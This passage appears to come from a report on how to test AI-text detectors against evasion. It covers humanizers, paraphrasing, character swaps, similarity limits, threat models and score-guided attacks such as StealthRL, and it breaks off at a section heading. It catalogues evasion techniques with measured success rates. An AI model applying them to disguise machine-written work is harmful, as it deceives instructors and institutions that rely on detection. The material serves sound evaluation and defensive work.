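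Synonym swaps often replace the model's probable words with less probable ones, which removes the evidence that probability-based detectors rely on. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 79.6% to 43.5%, and GLTR's from 62.6% to 31.2%. Trained classifiers rely on other patterns, and two of them caught more AI text after the swaps. Dugan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for one of these, the RoBERTa classifier: the swaps may have made the text look more like the GPT-2 output it had learned to flag. The synonyms came from BERT, a language model that is about as old as GPT-2 and was trained on similar data.

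A paraphrasing model rewrites whole sentences, but it also picks its words by probability, so the result can still look machine-written. The detector Binoculars caught slightly more text after paraphrasing than before, but the share caught by Winston, a commercial detector, fell from 71.0% to 52.6%.

**Generation.** Some changes are made while the model is generating text, so the finished text contains no odd characters to clean out. A repetition penalty pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have rated lower, which makes the text look more human to a probability-based detector. The penalty also makes trained classifiers less effective, probably because few developers had trained them on such text. On randomly drawn text from open chat models, it lowered the RoBERTa classifier's result from 71.4% to 19.5%.

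**Humanizers.** A commercial humanizer may combine several of these changes, so a tester has to measure its effect. In a separate experiment, *Humanized but Still True?* started from 92 passages by US federal agencies. Language models rewrote each passage in a deliberately stereotyped machine style, and an open humanizer then rewrote the results. Humanizing made the text easier for probability-based detectors to tell from the human originals. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65 for Binoculars and from 0.57 to 0.69 for Fast-DetectGPT. But it fell from 0.72 to 0.65 for RADAR, and from 0.94 to 0.86 for Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. A tester who tried only Binoculars would have concluded that the humanizer didn't work and missed its effect on RADAR and Jev. The pattern may not hold for ordinary essays, which aren't written in such an exaggerated machine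 style.

### Setting a limit on the damage

If a test allowed any amount of damage, every detector would fail it. An attacker could replace the essay with a page of random words, or with something a person really wrote, and the detector would have no good reason to flag either. Testers therefore count a change as successful evasion only if the altered text stays close enough to the original. Let x be the original, x′ the altered text, t the detector's threshold and m the minimum similarity. Evasion then requires all of the following:

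- score(x) ≥ t
- score(x′) < t
- similarity(x, x′) ≥ m

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 machine-written essays, but only 30 of those 90 after someone rewrites them. With no limit on damage, 60 of the 90 rewrites succeeded, a rate of 67%. If 20 of those 60 fall below m, the minimum similarity to the original, the success rate drops to 44%, even though the detector is the same. A detector vendor who wanted a flattering result would prefer a high m, and a company selling humanizers would prefer a low one, so a reported success rate means little unless the tester also states m and how they measured similarity.

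Similarity of meaning is one possible limit. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), which is about attacks on language software in general, also lists limits on grammatical errors, the number of edits and how suspicious the text looks to a reader.

*RAID* mainly used the last of these. Dugan and colleagues checked the altered texts by hand and made only as many changes as they thought a reader would overlook. For swapped capitals, this meant one word in 20. They also discarded an existing method for choosing synonyms because its substitutions were too easy to spot. But readers can overlook a change that makes a text false. One of the 11 attacks replaced digits at random, which could put a wrong date in a news article.

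Real humanizers vary widely in how much they damage a text. *DAMAGE* sorts them into three tiers by how faithful and fluent their output is. The best kept the tone, vocabulary and complexity of the original. The middle tier lowered the quality of the writing but kept the message, while the worst often added nonsensical phrases and distorted the meaning. A test that relied on tools from the bottom tier would overstate how much evasion damages a text when someone uses a better tool.

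### Checking that the meaning survives

Thousands of rewritten texts are too many to read carefully, so testers usually measure with software how similar each one is to the original. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. BERTScore, a related measure, matches the individual tokens of the two texts by their embeddings. Both measures run quickly on large numbers of texts, but both can miss a reversal of meaning.

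Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each edit changed the legal effect and left about 93% of the words in place. For example, replacing the French word for "must" with the word for "may" turns a duty into a choice. Baral then asked how far each measure moved, as a share of the distance between its score for an identical pair and its score for an unrelated pair:

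share = (identical − edited) ÷ (identical − unrelated)

| Measure | Identical pair | Edited pair | Unrelated pair | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (one version) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 2% |
| Embedding similarity (LaBSE model) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 4% |
| Language model asked to grade the pair | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 37% |
| Two-way entailment | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 67% |

The seven embedding and BERTScore measures changed by 2% to 4% of their range. A tester who required a similarity of at least 0.9 would have accepted a typical edited sentence as faithful.

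These similarity measures largely follow wording, which is a poor guide to whether an edit preserves meaning, because changing one word is often enough to reverse a claim and a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In an example about research grants from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

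In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found the same problem in working software that checks whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. The software caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96 for similarity, well above the cut-off of 0.60. The bad edits scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99, so a cut-off strict enough to stop most of the bad edits would also have stopped most of the faithful rewrites.

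Frias used small samples, and some embedding models did better than the one in the audited software. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the best two models separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. But the check did no better than chance on new examples when it used one of those two models with the same kind of cut-off.

Two-way entailment uses a model to check whether the original implies the rewrite and whether the rewrite implies the original. If the first check fails, the rewrite has probably added or changed something, and if the second fails, it has probably left something out. Baral took the lower of the two scores and found that it responded far more strongly to the legal edits than the similarity measures did.

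However, the entailment model often gives low scores to unchanged text. Identical pairs averaged only about 0.78, and just 1.3% of them reached 0.99, so a strict cut-off would reject faithful rewrites. Baral also notes that the edits resemble entailment models' training examples, and did not test faithful paraphrases for comparison. Frias tested an entailment model on both faithful and unfaithful rewrites. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of examples and 0.53, close to guessing, on a set from a separate writing session.

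A language model can also grade the rewrite, but its score depends heavily on the instructions. In Baral's test, a model given a detailed marking scheme gave the reversed clauses an average of 6.69 out of 10, because the scheme deducted one point per error and counted a reversal as one error. With a less detailed instruction, the same model was almost as sensitive to the reversals as entailment was, or slightly more so.

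A fluency score can't replace a check on meaning, because a fluent sentence can be false. It can also make a test circular. Testers usually measure fluency by perplexity and treat a low value as a sign of good writing. But human writing tends to have higher perplexity than machine writing, so a tester who rejects altered texts for high perplexity may be discarding the ones most likely to evade detection. Researchers also disagree about whether higher perplexity is better or worse. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts a rise in perplexity as damage, whereas *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) takes higher perplexity as evidence of more varied and complex text.

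People can judge whether a change preserves a text's meaning, but the question they are asked must be worded carefully. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns that readers may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ. It proposes asking readers to rate whether the meaning is preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepting a change only if the average rating reaches a set level.

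Readers disagree even when the question is clear. Baral reanalysed ratings by five law students of how well 297 simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Three students averaged about 7.6 out of 10 and the other two about 4.3, so whether a clause passed depended heavily on the reader. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses predicted the average rating better than any of the embedding, BERTScore or entailment measures. A tester who picked a measure because it agreed with human ratings could therefore end up measuring length instead of meaning.

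Numbers, names and quoted wording are easier to check. *Humanized but Still True?* used a program to check them, and two AI systems audited the results. In those audits, 84% to 100% of the changes the program reported were real, and it found 93% to 95% of the real changes. The program can't detect whether a number still describes the same thing. In one text, advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before, and the program missed this because the number 2 also appeared elsewhere.

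Baral recommends using automatic measures of legal meaning to decide which clauses people should read first. The same approach makes sense for a detector test. Software can check the rewrites that evaded detection for changed numbers and possible reversals of meaning, and people can judge the doubtful ones. They should also read a random sample of the rest, since every automatic check described here misses some bad rewrites.

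### Comparing attacks at several levels of damage

When a test reports a single success rate, an attack can look powerful just because the tester let it change more of the text. In *Stumbling Blocks*, Wang and colleagues therefore applied most of their attacks at several levels of damage, which they call budgets. They tested 12 attacks on eight detectors, mainly with short news-style texts by GPT-J, an open model from 2021. The attackers had no access to the detectors.

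Wang and colleagues measured the budget differently depending on the attack. For changes to characters, they counted the edits. For paraphrases, they used the BERTScore between the text before and after the attack. Changes to generation have no original text to compare against, so they used perplexity and MAUVE, which compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones.

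In *Stumbling Blocks*, changing two to six characters in a text of about 110 tokens pushed most of the detectors below an AUROC of 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the altered machine text as more human than real human writing. Two trained classifiers and a watermark still performed well. *RAID* also included misspellings, but they lowered GLTR's performance by less than 3 percentage points, whereas it collapsed in *Stumbling Blocks*. The two tests used different kinds of error in different texts, so a buyer who reads that a detector "resists typos" should ask what kind of typos were tested and how many.

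Testing several budgets also showed that more damage to the text doesn't always mean more evasion. Some trained classifiers got worse as the number of swapped words grew, then improved again. A test at only one budget could have measured only their worst performance or missed the drop.

Across all attacks and budgets, trained classifiers kept about 90% of their original AUROC on average, and probability-based detectors about 60%. These percentages can overstate how well a detector still works, because random guessing scores 0.5. GLTR kept 48%, but its AUROC fell from 0.84 to about 0.41, which is worse than chance. The averages also depend on how many high-damage versions the tester includes.

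At the same BERTScore, swapping words fooled detectors more often than paraphrasing sentences did, and Wang and colleagues treat this as a comparison at equal budgets. But BERTScore mostly reflects wording. A faithful paraphrase that changes every sentence can score lower than a single word swap that reverses the meaning, so two texts with equal BERTScores may have lost very different amounts of meaning. The finding probably holds for equal amounts of rewording, but it is still unclear whether word swaps also fool detectors more often for the same loss of meaning.

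In one of their attacks, Wang and colleagues reworded the prompts before the model wrote anything. The AUROC of SimpleAI, a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers, fell to 26% of its usual value. The text seemed as good as before, as measured by both perplexity and MAUVE. People often word their prompts differently without thinking about detectors, so this is better evidence about how detectors handle unfamiliar text than about evasion.

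The watermark withstood nearly every attack that Wang and colleagues tried. Only paraphrasing whole passages had much effect. It lowered the watermark's AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.76, presumably because it replaced many of the words that carried the hidden pattern.

Attackers also face trade-offs. *TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six attacks by how well they evaded detection, the quality of the text they produced and how much computation they needed, and no attack was best on all three.

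### Repeated paraphrasing

Someone can run a text through a paraphrasing tool several times, so a test with a single round may underestimate how well paraphrasing evades detection. In *PADBen*, Zha and colleagues compared one round with three. They used short human texts, human and machine paraphrases of them, and machine-written texts, some left unchanged and others paraphrased by a model once or three times. They tested 11 detectors, seven of which were general-purpose language models asked to act as detectors.

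The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that detectors "fail catastrophically" on repeatedly paraphrased text. The scores of RADAR, the best of the 11 detectors, hardly changed. When it had to identify which of two texts was machine-written, its AUROC was 0.910 for unaltered machine text and 0.909 for text paraphrased three times. On single texts, the figures were 0.793 and 0.797. RADAR's scores may have stayed stable because it was trained against a paraphrasing model.

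Paraphrasing lowered Fast-DetectGPT's score on pairs from 0.787 to 0.606. Most of the other detectors were already near chance on plain machine text, so paraphrasing could not lower their scores much further. Their poor results on paraphrased text are a reason not to use them on texts this short, whether or not anyone paraphrases.

RADAR's stability also has limited value because its detection rate was low to begin with. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught about 6% of single machine-written texts, with or without the three rounds of paraphrasing.

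The detectors were much worse at telling a paraphrased human text from a paraphrased machine text. RADAR's AUROC was 0.748 on pairs and 0.633 on single texts. The distinction is also harder for the tester to draw, because a model chose the final wording in both cases. This makes a rule that allows AI help with wording hard to enforce, as Pangram's results on polished peer reviews also suggested.

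Repeated rewriting can also get around a damage limit. In a smaller experiment, Zha and colleagues had a model paraphrase human texts ten times and measured how far each version had moved from the original in embedding space. The distance rose from 0.085 after two rounds to 0.134 after ten. Testers should always compare each version with the original, because a tester who compares it only with the previous version could approve every step while the text drifts further away.

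### A reversed claim and a student's own editing

Suppose a humanizer rewrites an 800-word essay about a medical trial. The new version reads well and evades the detector, but it says the drug reduced deaths when the original said it did not. The embedding similarity between the two versions will still be close to 1, and a program that checks for the original's names and numbers will find them all. If a human reader notices the error, the tester has to decide whether to count the rewrite as a successful evasion.

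How much damage a test should allow depends on what the writer needs from the text. A student who wants to pass a course might accept a factual error that loses a mark or two if the machine-written essay gets past the detector. The same kind of error could make medical advice worthless to the company publishing it. If a university's test excludes every rewrite with a factual error, it will overstate how well the detector would do against students, who can submit the flawed essays anyway. If it includes them all, it will count texts that a careful writer would never use as successes for humanizers.

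*Humanized but Still True?* found no reliable link between how well 11 commercial humanizers evaded detection and how much they damaged the text. The correlation between keeping details and evading detection was −0.46, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.65 to 0.08). The two tools that evaded detectors least still altered details in 55% and 45% of the relevant documents. A tester therefore can't apply a standard discount for damage to the success rate, and should report that rate twice, once counting all the rewrites that evaded detection and once counting only those that also kept their facts.

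Heavy editing by a person raises a different problem, because a change in the detector's verdict may be correct. For *Beemo* (2024), Artemova, Lucas and colleagues had experts edit the output of ten language models. The expert-edited texts evaded detectors, while texts edited by another model seldom passed as human. A literature review in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) concludes that human editing harms detection more than a change of model does.

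A student might start with a chatbot's draft, throw out half of it, reorder the argument and rewrite most of what is left. The final essay may have so little in common with the draft that a test with a strict similarity limit would leave it out, even though real students work this way. If the test includes the essay and labels it machine-written, a low score from the detector counts as a miss. Counting it as a miss is correct if the rules ban any use of AI, but wrong if they allow AI drafts as long as the student does the real work.

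A test can record how much a person changed a machine-written text, rather than only labeling the result "human" or "machine." *MixDetect* (2026) presents a detector that scores a text by its estimated amount of AI editing. The score was lower the more people had edited a machine-written text. *MixDetect* also compared human drafts and their human revisions with AI-edited versions of the same material. In all 86 sets, the AI-edited version scored higher than both human versions, so the detector distinguished ordinary revision from AI editing.

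A tester could sort edited essays by the share of the draft that the student replaced and report the detection rate for each group, much as Wang and colleagues did with their budgets. The university would still have to decide how much a student must rewrite for the essay to count as their own, and it should do so before seeing the results.

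## What the attacker knows and how far the attacker can query the detector

Two testers can agree on which changes count as evasion and still get very different results for the same detector if one assumes that the attacker has never used it and the other lets the attacker check every draft against it. A threat model sets out assumptions like these. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that it cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and warns that a claim of robustness cannot be properly tested without one. A vendor that says only that its detector "resists evasion" can dismiss any text that gets through as unrealistic, whereas a tester can check the claim that it catches 80% of essays rewritten by people who cannot query it.

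### Knowledge and access

Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the detector. This can include which product it is, how it works, what text its developers trained it on and, at the extreme, its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and uses to calculate scores. Access is what the attacker can submit to the detector and what the detector returns. Each submission is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make.

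An attacker can know a lot about a detector and have no way to query it, or the reverse. Moorhouse and Jia's students, who pay a seller for scores from their university's own tool, can query the detector but may have no idea how it works. A former employee of the vendor might know exactly what is in the training data but have no account to submit essays with. Knowledge guarantees access only when it includes the model's weights, because anyone who has them can run a private copy and query it without limit.

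The usual terms don't separate what an attacker knows from how far the attacker can query the detector. "Black-box" covers every attacker who can't see inside the detector, whether they can submit ten thousand texts or none. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows some details and has limited ways to interact with the system, but that category is also very broad. A test report is easier to interpret if it describes knowledge and access separately.

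### From no access to full internals

**Neither knowledge nor access.** A freelance writer who sends a machine-written article to a new client may not know which detector the client uses, if any. The writer can reword the article but can't find out whether that helped. A detector that fails a test at this level is also vulnerable to attackers with more knowledge or access, since they could do the same thing. A pass is much less informative, because it covers only people who are guessing.

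A student who can't use the university's detector may be able to practise on a similar one that is free and public. The student can edit an essay until the public detector passes it, and then hope that the university's detector passes it too. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) lists several commercial detectors, including one with limited free access.

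Whether this works depends on transfer, meaning how well an attack developed on one detector works against another. Transfer can be strong among text classifiers in general. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which texts altered to fool one classifier also fooled two classifiers of different designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time.

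AI-text detectors disagree fairly often even when nobody is trying to fool them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and half as human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of them. Pangram had flagged 108 (18%) of the 598 articles that GPTZero passed. The sample was deliberately balanced and the articles were not altered for the comparison, so 18% isn't the failure rate a student should expect. But the result does show that text can pass one leading detector and fail another.

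A test at this level measures how much protection an institution gets by keeping students from using its own detector. The result depends on how similar the practice detector is to the institution's, so a careful tester tries several practice detectors.

**Labels only.** A university might let students check a draft before they hand it in, and show them only whether the detector flags it. A student can then keep rewriting until a version passes. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n rewrites passes is:

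1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each rewrite independently had a 10% chance of evading the detector, a student would have a 10% chance of succeeding within one try, 41% within five and 88% within twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because rewrites of the same essay tend to share whatever the detector reacts to, so the chance would probably rise more slowly unless the student learned from the failures. Testers should therefore report the success rate at several query budgets, since a detector that catches 90% of rewritten essays on the first try might stop very few students who have twenty tries.

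An attacker who subscribes to the same commercial detector as the university usually sees a score as well as a label. If the threshold is 0.75 and an edit lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.85, the label stays the same, but the attacker can see that the edit helped. GPTZero also gives predictions for single sentences, and Copyleaks tags sentences as well as giving a probability. A test in which the attacker can see scores shows how well the detector resists a person or company that can tell which edits are working.

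A vendor's engineers have access to the **full internals** of their detector, as does anyone who downloads an open detector such as Binoculars or RADAR. If a school uses an open detector unmodified, any student with enough technical skill has the same access, so a test that assumes less would be too lenient.

Carlini and colleagues note that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against weaker attackers, but not the other way around. For text, this holds only if the weaker attackers are limited to the same changes as the attacker in the test, since a detector that withstands every possible synonym swap may still fail when someone restructures the paragraphs. The tester must also have found the best attack available, which is hard to confirm. If the detector fails against an attacker with full knowledge, that proves it has a weakness, but not that an ordinary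 student could find it.

### The attackers in three published tests

Dugan and colleagues chose *RAID*'s attacks for an adversary with "exactly one query and no knowledge of the detector". The one query is the actual submission, so its result comes too late to help the attacker. They consider not knowing the detector a real handicap, because the detectors they tested failed on different attacks, and an attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use will have trouble choosing an attack.

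Their results suggest how much that knowledge helps an attacker. Originality would catch 57% of machine-written texts on average if the attacker picked at random among the five attacks in the earlier table, but 5% if the attacker knew which of the five worked best against it. For GPTZero, the figures are 64% and 61%, so knowing the detector would hardly help. A buyer who looks only at a detector's average over a list of attacks will miss this difference. Dugan and colleagues expect attackers to respond by working out what a detector's developers trained it on, or by querying it repeatedly, but *RAID* measures neither.

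In *Stumbling Blocks*, Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector and had no access to it. They limited the attacker's access to the generator as well. The attacker could write prompts and adjust the settings that control how the model picks its words, as customers of closed models often can, but could not retrain the model. Even so, one group of their attacks required intervening while the model was producing the text, which someone using an ordinary chatbot can't do. Testers should also state what access to the generator each attack needs, because most students couldn't carry out an attack that requires control of it.

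*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) studies few-shot detection, in which developers have only a small number of labelled examples, such as 32 or 64, to train a detector. The attacker sees only the detector's labels and makes one query for each rewrite. This gives the attacker far more access than *RAID*'s single query, because an attacker who produces a thousand rewrites gets a thousand labels and can use the earlier rewrites and their labels to improve later ones.

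Duan and colleagues' attacker also starts with the detector's small training set, but not its weights or design. That is still more than any student knows about Turnitin. But the attacker doesn't see the detector's scores, which many commercial detectors show to paying customers. Duan and colleagues used this attacker to train a detector. Four attacks fooled it 10.04% of the time on average, 3.66 percentage points less often than they fooled the best earlier detectors. A buyer can't compare that 10% with a miss rate from *RAID*, because the detectors, the texts and the assumed attackers all differ.

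All three tests are black-box tests.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the everyday attacker

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key remains secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and tell testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Chai and colleagues make the same assumption for detectors of hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, partly because designs and source code are often public, and attackers may be able to infer or steal those that are not.

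Carlini and colleagues give a statistical reason to test against an attacker who knows the system. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a tester who tries a million has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who knows the system can search for one. They conclude that a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is the "bare-minimum" and that a buyer can learn almost nothing from it about later attacks. *RAID* and *Stumbling Blocks* are both close to this kind of test.

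Kerckhoffs allowed for one secret, the key. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a machine-learning defence if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A typical AI-text detector has nothing that meets both conditions. Replacing its weights means retraining it, and every answer it returns reveals a little about them. The threshold is easy to change, but an attacker who sees both scores and labels can soon estimate it.

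*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) presents KeyedLex, a watermark whose design is public except for its key. The key is a seed, a number from which the software draws several secret word lists. As a model writes, the grammar of each sentence determines which list the model favours in the next. Anyone can work out when the list changes, but not which words are on it. The operator can replace a leaked seed without redesigning the watermark. Keeping the lists secret is harder, since an attacker can try to learn them from enough watermarked text.

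Critics reply that this has little to do with how people attack machine-learning systems in practice. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point to abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and they want threat models to account for the attacker's costs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 industry practitioners and found that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available in practice, although every threat model it examined applied somewhere.

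Raff and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Robust models tend to be somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, so they ask how much accuracy is worth giving up. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all errors cost the same, the break-even point is:

acceptable loss of accuracy = accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. The cost of training it weakens the case further, and the paper advises most companies against it.

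The assumption of equal costs is hard to defend for a university. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are attacks. Under the formula, accuracy could then fall from 95% to 90.25%. The robust detector would catch about 45 more evaders but make about 45 more errors on ordinary essays. If those errors were false accusations, few universities would accept the trade. Raff and colleagues recognise that unequal costs can change the answer, and in this case unequal costs make a less accurate detector even harder to justify.

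But their argument is about whether a robust model is worth building, and testing a detector takes far fewer resources than building a robust one. They also say that attacks are more likely where a model is used on potentially hostile customers, as in fraud detection, than where it is used internally. An AI-text detector is closer to the fraud case, because the people it is supposed to catch choose what to submit.

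The evidence on simple tactics is mixed. In *Robustness of generative AI detection*, Fishchuk and Braun (2024) tried a broad range of attacks on six detectors, and most had no significant effect on the newest commercial detectors. But two years later, Karr and colleagues defeated Pangram and GPTZero with one commercial humanizer, without needing to know anything about the detectors. The humanizer's makers may have known a good deal about them, and had a strong commercial reason to buy access and study the scores.

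This makes the everyday attacker hard to place on the scale. A student who pays for a humanizer has no knowledge of the detector and no access to it, but benefits from what the tool's developers learned with their own knowledge and access. Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right that the student's own tactics are simple, but those tactics may include buying a tool from a well-informed attacker, so a test can't assume an ignorant one. A university should test with the tools its students can buy to estimate what is happening now. It should also test with an attacker who sees the detector's scores to find out what the next tool might achieve, but it shouldn't treat that test's failure rate as a forecast.

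### What access to scores can buy

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) measured what an attacker can gain from seeing a detector's scores. It used 14,656 machine-written and 15,310 human-written English texts and four open detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of the human texts. The fourth detector, MAGE, is a trained classifier released with the collection the texts came from. The table gives the TPR on a scale from 0 to 1.

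| Attack | Access to detectors | RoBERTa | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | MAGE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.203 | 0.388 | 0.367 | 0.843 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | None | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.158 | 0.720 | 0.284 |
| Paraphrase with a few queries | Four RoBERTa scores per text | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.666 | 0.217 |
| StealthRL | Scores from RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT during development only | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.024 |

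The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because the same model produced both sets of paraphrases with nearly the same settings. Four queries per text roughly halved the share of paraphrases that RoBERTa caught, and also lowered the results of the three detectors that the attacker never queried. The gain in evasion was modest, but the paraphrases kept their meaning equally well in both cases, with average two-way entailment scores of 0.967 and 0.965.

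StealthRL reduced detection far more, to a mean TPR of 0.024. It also worked on two detectors that Ranganath and Ramesh had not used in developing it, with a TPR of 0.002 for Binoculars and 0.089 for MAGE. The finished attack made no queries, but the reported settings imply about 240,000 scored rewrites per detector during development. A tester who reports a query budget of zero for such an attack should report the development budget alongside it.

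The attack's transfer to Binoculars isn't very surprising, because both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, the detector the attacker had practised on, work from word probabilities and used small models from several years ago. MAGE is stronger evidence that the attack transfers, because it detected 84% of the unaltered texts but under 9% of the rewritten ones. Ranganath and Ramesh don't claim that the weakness extends to every kind of detector.

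A buyer can draw only limited conclusions from these numbers. The RoBERTa detector was trained on GPT-2's output, and Binoculars ran on two small versions of GPT-2. Even at a looser 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught only 48% of the unaltered texts, compared with about 80% in Dugan and colleagues' test, though that test also used different texts. Three of the four detectors missed more than 60% of the machine-written texts before any attack. The attack success rate is 55.0% with no attack, so the reported 97.6% includes many texts that needed none. Ranganath and Ramesh tested no commercial detectors.

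StealthRL's rewrites also lost a lot of meaning. Their average entailment score was 0.316, and a language model that graded the writing gave them 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. A test with a strict limit on damage would have rejected many of them. Some of the gap between 0.284 and 0.024 may therefore come from this damage rather than from access to scores. Ranganath and Ramesh call the method a stress test for this reason.

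An attacker can also evade a detector without querying it if the detector has an obvious weakness. In the same experiment, replacing characters with look-alikes lowered the mean TPR to 0.034 without any queries. Cleaning the text before scoring it would probably reverse most of that drop.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A vendor or university can respond by hiding the detector's scores or limiting how often users can query it. Without scores, attackers can't see whether an edit is helping until the label changes, so they learn less from each query. They can still use trial and error, because the label shows when a version passes. *LBA* (2026) found that attacks on text classifiers in general can succeed with only labels and a small number of queries.

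Limiting queries makes it slower and more expensive to try many versions of one essay, and the vendor can notice a long series of near-identical submissions. But a limit has to be very low to matter. In Ranganath and Ramesh's experiment, four queries per text were enough to halve RoBERTa's detection rate. A per-account cap also does little against a seller or humanizer company with many accounts.

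Neither measure affects an attacker who practises on another detector or downloads an open one. StealthRL would have worked just as well if Binoculars and MAGE had been closed to queries. Hiding a detector's scores doesn't remove its weakness, so a university that hides them is assuming that no outsider has found it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest student to contest an accusation. A university could refuse to check drafts before submission but give an accused student the full result afterwards. The student may need that result to mount a defence, and a single score for one essay is little help to an attacker.

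### Testing a closed product from outside

An independent tester of a commercial detector has the same kind of access as an attacker, and sometimes less. Dugan and colleagues report that vendors usually charge by the token for use of an API, an interface that lets software submit texts automatically. The models are private, so testers can't run the full-knowledge test that Carlini and colleagues want without the vendor's help.

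Fees can also limit testing. A test with 1,000 essays, ten attacks and 20 queries for each altered essay needs 200,000 submissions. A humanizer company can treat that as a business expense, but a university researcher may only be able to afford one query per text, and so test a weaker attacker than the real one. Some vendors help with the cost. Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its API, and their results were unfavorable to Pangram. But vendors can choose who gets free access.

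What a tester can measure depends on what the detector returns. A tester who gets scores can choose the false-positive rate, while one who gets only labels has to use the vendor's threshold and can measure only a single pair of error rates. It can also be hard to decide whether a label is right or wrong. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, which returned three labels, with "AI-assisted" in the middle. The study counted an AI-rewritten abstract as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written, the choice most favourable to the product. Even so, the share of these abstracts that Pangram missed ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

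Closed products also change. Four papers from October 2025 to November 2026 used four different versions of Pangram:

| Paper | Pangram version |
|---|---|
| *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* | 2 |
| *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* | 3.0 |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | 3.3.2 |
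| *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) | 4.1 |

The newspaper study warns that its examples may come from a newer version of the detector than its results do. The third paper appeared in October 2026, two months after eesel AI reviewed Pangram 4, so it was already describing an older product. The peer-review study identifies the version of GPTZero only by an access date, "03.01.2026", which could mean 3 January or 1 March.

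A vendor can replace the model behind an interface without telling anyone, even halfway through a test. If the first half of the essays went to one version and the second half to another, an apparent difference between two attacks could be due to the change of model. The testers who used version 3.3.2 reported that it had served all their requests. Where the interface doesn't reveal the version, a tester can submit the same few dozen texts at the beginning and end and compare the scores, since a shift would suggest that the model had changed. Running the attacks in random order also helps, because it spreads each one over the whole period.

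Testers also need to know what the vendor claims. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations and reference lists outside the product's scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from PDFs. Carlini and colleagues would say that a failure outside the stated scope is worth reporting but doesn't disprove the vendor's claim. A university should still want to know about such a failure, because its students submit PDFs with reference lists, and some use AI to translate.

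Terms of use can also limit testing by forbidding automated submissions, attempts to work out how the model functions, or publication of the results. An honest tester has to follow these terms or get written permission, while an attacker can ignore them. A university has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can ask the vendor for scores as well as labels, a version number with every result, notice before the model changes, and the right to run its own attacks and publish what it finds.

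## Fixed lists of attacks and attackers who adapt

Besides deciding what the attacker knows and can query, a tester has to decide when the attacker acts. In a fixed benchmark such as *RAID*, which has 11 attacks, the tester chooses the attacks in advance and applies the same ones to every detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker looks for whatever works against the finished detector. A student who edits an essay until the university's detector passes it is an adaptive attacker, and so is a humanizer company that changes its product after a vendor updates its detector.

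Fixed benchmarks are easy to repeat and put every detector through the same test, so they are good for comparing products, but they don't reliably predict how a detector will perform against someone who is trying to evade it.

### The 2025 shared task on *RAID*

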